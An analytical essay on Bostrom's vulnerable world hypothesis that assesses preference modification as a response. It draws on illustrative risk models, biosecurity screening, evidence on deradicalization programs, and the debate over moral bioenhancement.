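# Preference modification as a response to the vulnerable world hypothesis

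## Bostrom's hypothesis and the four responses he considers

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the conjecture that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world order changes greatly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he also sorted the dangers it covers into types and considered four ways humanity might respond. One of the four, which he calls preference modification, is to change what people want so that nobody, or almost nobody, would use a catastrophic invention. He thinks this could help a little but could not be enough, a judgement that follows largely from how he sets up the problem.

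Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people cannot un-invent what they have invented. He uses "technology" to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines. He admits that the metaphor is crude because some inventions have to come before others, researchers often have clues about what they are about to draw, and many people draw at once. In a 2019 conversation with Chris Anderson of the conference organization TED (transcript on the subtitling site Amara), he added golden balls, inventions that would protect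 against black ones. He does not know in which order the two kinds will come out.

Bostrom's main example changes one fact in the history of nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In the example, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and other physicists would have found the method on their own. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces would remain everywhere. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance without electricity or glass.

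Anderson objected that if nuclear reactions were so easy to start, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do on purpose but do not happen by chance. For example, anyone can stack ten blocks, but nobody finds such stacks in nature. This reply seems right, because the Earth's long survival is good evidence against dangers that natural processes could trigger but weak evidence against those that require deliberate assembly.

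### The hypothesis and the default condition

In its exact form the hypothesis is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

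- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems or protecting global commons, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
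- Diverse motivations. There is a large population of actors, both individuals and states, with a wide and recognizably human spread of motives. Many of them act to a substantial degree from self-interest (money, power, status, comfort, convenience). A few would do things that destroy civilization even if they paid heavily for it themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over their own citizens. Murder, for example, continues even in countries that work hard to prevent it. Leaving the default condition through better policing or governance would require people to build new capacities, while leaving it through changes in motives would require them to narrow a variety that has always been part of human life.

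Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it does at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of all people alive, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

Bostrom deliberately sets the bar far below human extinction. He wants to know whether life in the default condition could turn out badly enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to leave it, and the repeated loss of whole regions would count. The lower bar also widens the range of cases in which motives matter, because it includes dangers that require hundreds of destructive people as well as those that a single person could bring about.

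### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization, whatever the consequences for themselves. He thinks this group is never empty because, among enough people, somebody will choose any given act, however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating. The motives he lists are ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge for perceived injustice, extortion, delusion or mental illness, and the wish to see what would happen. He writes that if any randomly selected person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city, it "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that hundreds of people would each do so if they easily could.

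Bostrom's argument depends almost entirely on that assumption, and he gives fairly little direct evidence for it. He points to malicious hackers, who have crippled city services for ransom and done economic damage out of ideology or curiosity, though he grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. He also cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and, in his view, would likely have used them. These cases show that the group has had members, but not how large it is. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no threat could deter, but he cites no survey or count to support the figure.

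The variety of motives makes preference modification harder. Someone who destroys a city for extortion or out of curiosity may not want civilization to end. But in the "easy nukes" case, a few hundred such people could devastate civilization without sharing a purpose or having any contact with one another. Even a program that ended ideological hatred would not change the extortionists' motives.

Belonging to the residual does not by itself give anyone the power to do harm, so Bostrom distinguishes it from the set of empowered actors, who are able to use a given destructive technology whatever their motives. The danger comes from actors who are in both groups. With nuclear weapons, this overlap has stayed small because only nine states have them and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group ever has.

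### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who would do the damage and why.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. "Easy nukes" is the standard example. A pathogen that could kill billions from a single release would also qualify, even if making it took a semi-skilled team of five people a year.

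A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a few powerful actors, usually states, gain both the ability and an incentive to cause devastation. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike", a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's arsenal before the other side could retaliate. Even if neither side wanted war, each might have attacked for fear that the other was about to.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. As with the first strike, the people who do the harm have normal motives. There would be no problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive cars did so.

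A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk, whose discovery leads by default to accidental devastation. Bostrom's clear example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter. Existing analyses rate the chance of this as negligible, but such analyses can contain mistakes. Scientists calculated that the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

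Changed motives would not prevent a Type-0 disaster, because nobody intends any harm. Bostrom defines these disasters as ones in which the people in charge would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they believe the benefits exceed the risks. If rivals knowingly run a risk because they fear falling behind, the disaster is Type-2a, and a change of motives could matter. More caution might avert some Type-0 accidents, and one could call caution a motive, but Bostrom treats it as a separate countermeasure and a weak one, because less careful people may soon get hold of the same technology.

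### The four responses

The truth of the hypothesis would not mean that civilization is doomed. Bostrom speaks of stabilization when the world order has changed enough that a vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe, and he derives the possible responses from the wording of the hypothesis itself. Devastation is extremely likely only if technological development continues and the default condition persists. So one can act on the technology, or on any of the three features of the default condition:

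1. Restrict technological development. This leaves the default condition as it is and tries to keep the black ball in the urn.
2. Change the distribution of motives, which would remove the feature of diverse motivations.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing, which would remove the limit on what states can stop individuals and small groups from doing.
4. Establish effective global governance, which would remove the limit on the world's ability to solve coordination problems between states.

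Removing one feature does not always stabilize the world. Perfect policing inside each country would not stop two governments from racing to strike first, and a treaty between governments would not by itself stop a lone attacker. Bostrom thinks that policing and governance together would deal with most vulnerabilities. A complete change of motives would, in principle, address a similarly wide range. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe for general readers, describes this as re-engineering human nature to eliminate the apocalyptic residual, the readiness of powerful actors to risk devastation for national security, and the public's habit of putting convenience ahead of important global goods. The essay adds that this seems very difficult to achieve and would carry risks of its own. The objection is therefore that complete success is unlikely and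 partial success might achieve little.

Bostrom's second response is that there should not exist "a large population of actors" with a wide and recognizably human distribution of motives. He distinguishes two ways to achieve this. Preference modification changes what the actors want while their number stays roughly constant. The alternative is to reduce the number of independent actors through closer coordination. For instance, if ten states put their armed forces under one command, fewer parties can start a war, even if no government has become more peaceable. Bostrom leaves coordination for his discussion of governance.

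Deterrence changes what a would-be attacker expects to suffer, but not the wish to attack. Bostrom lists it among narrower countermeasures such as secrecy and control of materials. He thinks it is inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies, because some members of the apocalyptic residual would act even if they were certain the police would catch them.

One of Bostrom's examples of preference modification does not fit these distinctions well. He recommends closer screening of applicants to certain biology laboratories, which affects who has access to the technology but does not change anyone's preferences. It counts as preference modification only if the relevant distribution is that of preferences among empowered actors.

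Popular accounts have further blurred the distinctions between the responses. TED's notes on the 2019 session, *Possibility* (2019), give the second response as "eliminate bad actors". On stage Bostrom said that "eliminate" could mean incarcerating such people, killing them, or persuading them to a better view of the world. Of these, only persuasion changes anyone's motives. Imprisonment on suspicion belongs with preventive policing, where Bostrom discusses it in the paper.

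### How far Bostrom commits himself

Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. When Anderson asked him whether a black ball lies ahead, he said it was hard to tell. He claims that the paper's concepts are useful for thinking about humanity's situation, but that drawing firm policy conclusions would require taking other considerations into account.

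Bostrom is more definite about preference modification. He thinks it could be "a useful adjunct to other means of stabilization", but that it is difficult to carry out and would offer very partial protection at best without an extreme re-engineering of human nature worldwide. In his conversation with Anderson, he said that it is good to try to deter and persuade people, but that we should not rely on this as our only safeguard.

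Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world governance, which readers have often missed. In *How to Protect Humanity From the Invention That Inadvertently Kills Us All*, a news report on the TED conversation, Brown wrote that Bostrom "proposes two key systems" and called them chilling, though the article also quotes Bostrom's warning about massive risks in both. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attributes to him the view that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires continuous surveillance of everyone on earth. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Bostrom does not claim this, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is a biological black ball that would let one malicious act kill billions.

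Bostrom says that a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction within anyone's reach would require worldwide real-time surveillance, but he does not say that the world should, all things considered, acquire that capacity. He thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason to acquire it, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he does not estimate that probability.

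## When anyone could destroy a city: why fewer would-be attackers may barely lower the risk

Even in the "easy nukes" case, one person could not wreck civilization, because taking hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard. The danger is that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, as Bostrom expects. He thinks the first attack would make others more likely, since everyone would then have the idea in mind.

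How easy an attack must be to count as a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how much damage it does. If a five-person team could make a doomsday pathogen in a year, Bostrom would expect civilization to end within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. If the team could instead build only one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction, so this might not qualify.

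This is why he sees little promise in changing motives here. If one willing person is enough to cause the devastation, shrinking the apocalyptic residual doesn't help until nobody is left in it. If it takes an attacker in each of several hundred cities, the residual has to be somewhat larger, but he calls this "still a very low bar". He finds it plausible that halving the residual would cut the expected risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate leaves out indirect effects, such as a more benevolent public supporting stronger institutions.

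### Where the 5 or 10 per cent could come from

Bostrom gives a reason for these figures but no calculation. Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that a number between 1 and 10 is about as probable as one between 10 and 100. The reconstruction below shows how that assumption could produce his estimate.

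Let N be the number of attackers it takes, and let its possible values cover m orders of magnitude, starting from a lowest value N₀. Devastation follows if the residual, R, is at least as large as N. The probability of devastation is then the share of the logarithmic range that lies below R:

P = log₁₀(R / N₀) / m

Halving R subtracts log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, from the numerator, so P falls by 0.301/m. That is about 10 percentage points if the range spans three orders of magnitude, and about 5 if it spans six. If R is still above the whole range after being halved, P stays at 100 per cent.

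Bostrom may instead have meant 5 or 10 per cent of whatever the risk was before. This reading gives similar numbers, which no longer depend on the width of the range. If the range starts at one attacker and extends beyond the residual R, halving the residual removes a fraction 0.301/log₁₀ R of the risk. For a residual of 8,000, which is one person in a million in a world of eight billion, this is 7.7 per cent. Halving the risk would mean cutting the residual to its square root, about 89 people, which would require changing the minds of almost 99 in every 100 potential attackers.

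| Size of residual | Share of world population | Fall in risk if the residual halves | Residual at which the risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 in 10 million | 10.4% | 28 |
| 8,000 | 1 in 1 million | 7.7% | 89 |
| 80,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 6.1% | 283 |

Bostrom's "one in a million" is a guess, but the table suggests that his conclusion depends little on it. Changing the residual's size a hundredfold moves the result only from about 10 per cent to about 6 per cent.

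Bostrom's illustration of the assumption raises a harder problem. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he writes, it may be roughly as likely that the number is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. His threshold for devastation is 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion deaths. Reaching it with these five technologies would take about 1,200, 120, 12, two and one attackers respectively. Residuals of 8,000 and 4,000 both exceed all of these numbers, so on Bostrom's figures halving the residual would gain nothing unless most of its members failed or never tried. His 5 or 10 per cent fits better with a group of at most a thousand or so people who would carry out a successful attack.

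### When one attacker is enough

A simple model, again not Bostrom's, helps with the case in which a single success is fatal. If attacks succeed or fail independently of one another, the probability of at least one success is

P = 1 − exp(−L)

where L is the expected number of successful attacks over some period. L depends on how many people are willing, how many of them have the means, and how often they succeed. With 8,000 willing people, of whom one in a thousand succeeds, L is 8 and P is 99.97 per cent. Halving L to 4 only brings P down to 98.2 per cent, and P does not fall to 50 per cent until L is about 0.7. But if L starts at 0.02, halving it to 0.01 nearly halves P, from about 2 per cent to about 1.

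So Bostrom slightly overstates the point when he says that reductions do nothing unless they reach zero. Only the expected number of successful attacks has to come close to zero, and this can happen while some willing people remain, provided that few of them have the means.

Reducing the number of attackers also delays the disaster. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled E people or groups who can each end civilization, with the same probability p of doing so in any year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − p)^(Ey), which is almost the same as the formula above with L = Epy. The median survival time is about 0.7/(Ep), so halving p doubles it. With 10,000 capable people and a yearly chance of one in ten million each, the cumulative risk reaches 1 per cent after about ten years. With half that yearly chance, it would take about twenty years.

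Sotos had some data for E. He counted almost 180,000 names that appeared on five or more papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, though he stresses that far fewer people engineer organisms. He had only assumptions for p, as did Cooper, who also used one in ten million in the earlier model that Sotos builds on. Sotos adds that averages can mislead, because somebody who learns a technique in order to end civilization has a p close to 1, and one such person can cancel the benefit of everybody else becoming more peaceful.

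### Screening laboratory staff

The model also explains an exception that Bostrom makes. A new black-ball technology might at first require special equipment and training, so that for several years only the staff of certain biology laboratories could use it. L would then be small, and excluding even a few dangerous people could meaningfully lower the risk. Bostrom sees this period as time to prepare more lasting protection.

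The United States already runs such a system, the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. The government tightened it after letters containing anthrax killed five people and sickened 17 in 2001. Health and agriculture authorities run the program jointly, and an FBI unit checks the records of everyone who applies. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. That year the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a formal finding of mental incapacity. None of these grounds concerns what a person intends to do with the pathogens.

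HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*, a US health department rule, also requires laboratories to assess staff before giving them access to the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, and to monitor them afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives three examples of an insider threat: a person who joins a laboratory to steal a pathogen, an employee whom outsiders coerce or manipulate, and a legitimate researcher who becomes dangerous after a major life event. Screening before access would miss the third, so the guidance relies on observation and on reports from colleagues and the employees themselves.

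People who want a pathogen have a reason to apply for laboratory jobs, so laboratory staff are not a random sample of humanity. If they were, and one person in a million belonged to the residual, the chance of finding even one member among 8,902 people would be under 1 per cent. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax attacker was an insider, Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory. One offender in a workforce close to 8,902 would be a much higher rate than one in a million, although mailing anthrax is very different from wanting to destroy a city.

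A court-ordered review found that Ivins had a long psychiatric history that should have disqualified him, according to CBS News' *Panel* (2011). He had left it off his annual medical forms. Investigators never interviewed a former psychiatrist he had named, and colleagues who saw him deteriorate did not report it. Ivins died before any trial, and a separate scientific panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone did not prove his guilt, according to Physics Today's *Scientific evidence insufficient against Ivins in anthrax case, says independent review panel* (2011). If he was guilty, better use of the existing checks might have stopped him, but that would not mean attackers can be recognized in advance. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the court-ordered panel believed in a bioterrorist profile.

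Bostrom names two gaps in the present system. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so a determined person can look for a country with laxer ones. The rules also still concentrate on samples of microbes, while security experts increasingly worry about information and techniques. The second gap seems more serious, because no one can restrict who sees a published method the way a laboratory can restrict who handles its samples. Once a method works outside specialized laboratories, the people who could use it are no longer a group small enough to screen.

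### How much of the result comes from the definition

By definition, a Type-1 vulnerability is a technology that makes devastation extremely likely given the existing apocalyptic residual. Bostrom therefore considers the effect of halving the number of attackers only in cases where there are more than enough of them. In the single-attacker model, these are the cases where L is large, so halving never does much. If a technology carried a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, halving the number of attackers would remove about half of that risk, but the technology would not be Type-1. Changing motives may therefore help more against destructive technologies in general than Bostrom's estimate for Type-1 suggests.

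The definition also treats devastation as all or nothing. Suppose each attacker kills a million people. Then 3,000 attackers kill 3 billion people, and 1,500 kill 1.5 billion. Both totals are above the threshold, so halving the number of attackers saves 1.5 billion lives without changing the risk of "devastation". The threshold suits Bostrom's purpose, but it is a poor measure of how much good a smaller residual would do.

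The figure of 5 or 10 per cent comes from the logarithmic assumption, not from the definition alone. If N were instead equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10,000, a residual of 8,000 would bring an 80 per cent risk and a residual of 4,000 a 40 per cent risk, so halving the residual would halve the risk. This alternative seems less plausible, because it gives a 90 per cent chance that devastation takes more than 1,000 attackers and almost no chance that one would be enough. Low numbers are hard to dismiss because some pathogens spread on their own. Bostrom's assumption is a sensible way to express ignorance about orders of magnitude, and he says only that one should "arguably" make it. It supports the claim that halving the residual would reduce the risk by much less than half, but not a figure as exact as 5 or 10 per cent.

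### Can the residual shrink or grow?

The discussion so far has treated the residual as a number to be reduced from outside. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom pays little attention to who the people in the residual are and how they came to be that way. He compares the residual to the richest 1 per cent, a group whose membership changes every year. He thinks researchers should ask which experiences lead people into the residual, and his answer is totalitarianism, by which he means both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them.

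He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković thinks that totalitarianism creates such people in two ways. Some embrace its contempt for ordinary values, while others lose their faith in the world and slide into cynicism and hatred of mankind. He proposes policies to limit totalitarian movements and programs to deradicalize people whom they have already affected. (His other proposal is a map of dangerous technologies.)

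Brutality plausibly produces some people who want to destroy everything, but Ćirković has no data on what share of the residual they make up. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who came to the same cause through radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that Bostrom cites, developed in democratic Japan. One could call its ideology totalitarian, but if the term covers every doctrine that leads to mass murder, Ćirković's claim becomes true by definition.

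Ćirković argues that deradicalization would delay a catastrophe, which agrees with Sotos's model, but he does not expect it to reduce the residual to zero. He also argues that even Type-1 attacks probably require some minimum number of people working together. If an attack takes five people, and potential partners meet at random, halving the share of willing people would make groups of five willing people 32 times rarer. But extremists do not meet at random, and the internet helps them find one another. The argument also does not apply to "easy nukes", where each attacker can act alone.

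Ćirković also warns of a vicious circle in which governments that fear the residual expand surveillance and policing, the world's drift towards totalitarianism radicalizes more people, and the larger residual seems to justify still more surveillance. Whether this would leave the world less safe depends on how strong these effects are, which nobody has measured. If surveillance doubled the number of would-be attackers but cut each one's chance of success to a tenth, the expected number of successful attacks would still fall by four fifths. The worst case may be a partial system that is intrusive enough to radicalize people but not effective enough to stop them. Ćirković accepts that something like universal surveillance could prove necessary if humanity is unlucky.

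### What deradicalization programs have achieved

Evidence about existing programs is thin. The *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* covers efforts to change people who are already violent extremists. Of 11,836 studies published up to 2019, only 17 contained a sufficiently robust evaluation. Deradicalization, which aims to change beliefs, was harder to carry out and on average less effective than disengagement, which aims to get people out of extremist groups and back into society. Education and job training did better than religious instruction or online attempts to challenge violent ideologies. The reviewers warn that the studies have substantial weaknesses. They also checked work published from 2020 to 2024 and reached largely the same conclusions.

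This is discouraging for preference modification, because it has to change beliefs and desires. Today, a man who leaves a violent group but keeps its ideas is much less dangerous, since he has lost his comrades, money and weapons. If anyone could easily make a nuclear weapon, he would not need them to destroy a city.

*Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed programs outside the criminal justice system for people aged up to 19. Only one of the 29 included studies had a design that could show whether a program worked. It compared at-risk young people who attended a group program with others who also received individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were 82 per cent lower for those with the extra support (odds ratio 0.181, 95 per cent confidence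 interval 0.037 to 0.896). Lewis and colleagues judged the study to have a serious risk of bias and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show whether the programs work.

Taken at face value and, very generously, applied to every potential mass murderer in the world, that result would reduce a residual of 8,000 to about 1,450. On the logarithmic reconstruction, the risk of devastation would fall by only 19 per cent.

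Other reviews do not fill the gap. XCEPT (2022) reviewed 34 studies for the British foreign ministry and called the evidence on prison programs for violent extremists "very poor". *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* maps 70 evaluations, none of which measured whether extremists reoffended. Researchers have run better trials of messages that counter extremist propaganda, but the 19 studies in *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* mainly tested them on university and high-school students. The Institute for Futures Studies (2022) points out that, without evaluations, nobody can answer the criticism that some programs make matters worse.

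Even better studies of the same kind could not show that no one would remain dangerous. If 300 people completed a program and none went on to violence, the true failure rate could, by the usual statistical rule, be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, 80 people out of 8,000 would remain dangerous. To show that fewer than one in 8,000 did, researchers would have to follow about 24,000 participants without seeing a failure. They would also have to assume that people would behave the same way once destroying a city became easy, which no study can test in advance.

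These programs also reach only people whom the police, a school or a family has already noticed, and those are mostly ideological extremists. Someone who would destroy a city out of curiosity or a private delusion may never have joined a group or broken a law, and new people reach adulthood every year. Changing the motives of people nobody can identify would require changing everyone's, which is one reason some philosophers have turned to biomedical means.

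## Changing the motives of states and of whole populations

Bostrom is more hopeful about changing motives when only a few actors have the power to cause devastation. His example of a Type-2a vulnerability, the "safe first strike", involves only the two Cold War superpowers. In it, missile submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a wide area, and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond. He thinks the situation would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other roughly as Finland and Sweden do.

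A simple calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows how a government's attitudes affect whether it strikes first. Let a government value lasting peace at 1, suffering a first strike at 0, and striking first at s. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at q, waiting is worth 1 − q on average, so striking looks better whenever q exceeds 1 − s. A government that cares little about killing millions of foreigners might have an s of 0.9 and attack once q passed 10 per cent, while one that found the killing abhorrent might have an s of 0.3 and wait unless q passed 70 per cent. Goodwill on one side also lowers q on the other, but only if the other side believes in it. A government that became peaceful while its rival stayed hostile might be destroyed.

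Bostrom expects such a change to be difficult, though less difficult than converting almost every member of the apocalyptic residual. The states are few, everyone knows which they are, and partial success would still reduce the risk. If each of two states independently had a 50 per cent chance of attacking over some period, the chance of an attack would be 75 per cent. Halving both chances would reduce it to 44 per cent.

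Making a state's leaders peaceful would not remove the danger from officers or successors who felt differently. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for part of the Cold War the United States delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down. During the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases". Type-2a actors also need not be states. Bostrom's real-world example is a race to build machine superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. Making one developer more cautious does little good in such a race unless the others are cautious too.

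Relations between states can improve. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and are now close allies, although their alliances and economies changed along with their attitudes, so it is hard to say how much the change in attitudes contributed. It is less clear that such a change can be brought about on purpose. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell connect the decline in war with the spread of liberal democracies, which are less inclined to fight. Fabiano (2020), in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*, doubts that states have become more peaceful at all. He cites research suggesting that they fight less because they are now, on average, farther apart, and a statistical analysis that found that the peace since the world wars is not enough to establish a trend. He adds that the attempt to bring democracy to Iraq by force cost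 over a trillion dollars and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. This is an extreme case, as he partly concedes, but he replies that a single rogue state with a powerful enough technology could undo everyone else's progress.

### Resisting a small private gain

A Type-2b vulnerability depends on the motives of a large part of humanity. Bostrom imagines an action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. Few people would take it for nothing, but more would as X rose. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the population, which he thinks fits with how little most people give to global charity.

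Suppose a dramatic increase in altruism raised this figure from 1 to 2 per cent. The increase would avert disaster only if the gain lay between 1 and 2 per cent. Enough people would have resisted a smaller gain anyway, and too many would still give in to a larger one.

How narrow this band is depends on how large the gains are likely to be. Suppose, for illustration, that the gains are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and 100 per cent of income, the same kind of assumption Bostrom makes about the number of attackers. If half the population gives in at a gain of T per cent, the share of scenarios averted is log₁₀(T / 0.1) / 3.

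| Gain at which half the population gives in | Share of scenarios averted |
|---|---|
| 1% of income | 33% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% |

Each doubling of T adds ten percentage points. If gains above 10 per cent of income never occurred, each doubling would add fifteen points, still a modest gain for a doubling of human altruism. Bostrom thinks even one doubling would be hard to achieve, since advertisers, religions, social movements and schools already compete to shape what people want.

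His starting figure may be too pessimistic. He notes that people might sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a global harm than to contribute to a global good, in which case charitable giving is a poor guide. If the true figure is already 5 per cent, then according to the table 57 per cent of scenarios would be averted without changing anyone's motives. But people's reluctance to do harm is probably weakest in this kind of case, because each person contributes little and the victims are mostly strangers; many people who worry about climate change still drive, for example.

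The damage from a Type-2b vulnerability depends mainly on how the typical person behaves, and hardly at all on the fanatics who matter so much in "easy nukes". A treatment that made ordinary people somewhat more altruistic could therefore help, even if it had no effect on anyone in the apocalyptic residual.

### The case for moral bioenhancement

Bostrom allows one exception, an extreme re-engineering of human nature worldwide, but he does not propose it. The closest thing to a proposal for this is moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical means to improve moral motives or behaviour. Its best-known advocates, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, first made their case in 2008 and developed it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They defend it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*.

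Persson and Savulescu think that evolution fitted human morality to small groups with simple tools, whose members could affect only their immediate surroundings. In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states acquired technology that could destroy life on Earth, and Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, "perhaps millions", to acquire such power in the twenty-first. They also argue that it is easier to harm than to help. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. The extreme case is "ultimate harm", which makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. Nobody could do an equally great good, because no act can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

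Since a huge population will always include some people who want to cause mass destruction, Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity must improve its motives by any effective means. They doubt that education is enough, because they see little moral improvement since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates compared with the progress of technology. They would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they argue have a biological basis, citing similarities between identical twins and, for altruism, average differences in empathy between women and men. They admit that biomedical techniques for doing this are not imminent and could well take too long to develop.

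The argument covers two different tasks. The threat of malevolent individuals with terrible weapons resembles a Type-1 vulnerability and calls for removing rare motives. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) describes the 2012 book as also concerned with global collective-action problems such as climate change. These resemble Type-2b vulnerabilities, where more altruism in the average person would help somewhat.

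In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancement should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most needed it would be the least inclined to take it. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, says they still defended this view in 2013 but have since moved away from it. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, complain that Persson and Savulescu's recent work neither advocates compulsion nor rejects it.

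### Science, freedom and balance

Developing moral enhancement would take a lot of scientific research. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that Persson and Savulescu fear the scientific progress their remedy depends on. If research continues, malevolent people may get hold of its results, and if it stops, moral enhancement will never be developed. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu reply that they want to direct some research towards moral enhancement, sped up by cognitive enhancement if necessary, rather than halt science. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the weapons could still arrive before the remedy, and Persson and Savulescu give no reason to expect otherwise.

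The philosopher John Harris objects on grounds of freedom. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* he argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would abolish virtue along with vice. Persson and Savulescu reply that if freedom is compatible with having causes that fully determine our choices, then enhancement just makes us choose well more often, as a good person already does. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, then enhancement cannot be fully effective, and we remain free. This second possibility may preserve freedom, but some enhanced people could then still choose to attack, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stabilize the world against a single attacker.

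The dispute later turned to a thought experiment that Persson and Savulescu call the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks any decision to commit an atrocity. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the loss of freedom that remains. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the choice to try to be good. Whether the machine counts as moral enhancement does not matter for preventing devastation. But it would block decisions at the last moment rather than change what people generally want, so it is closer to preventive policing than to preference modification.

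Harris also thinks that moral enhancement must be largely cognitive enhancement, because understanding corrects errors such as racism. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, agree that the two are hard to separate, since wisdom is both a cognitive and a moral good. Persson and Savulescu accept that knowledge helps against racism, but reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it, so motivation needs attention too.

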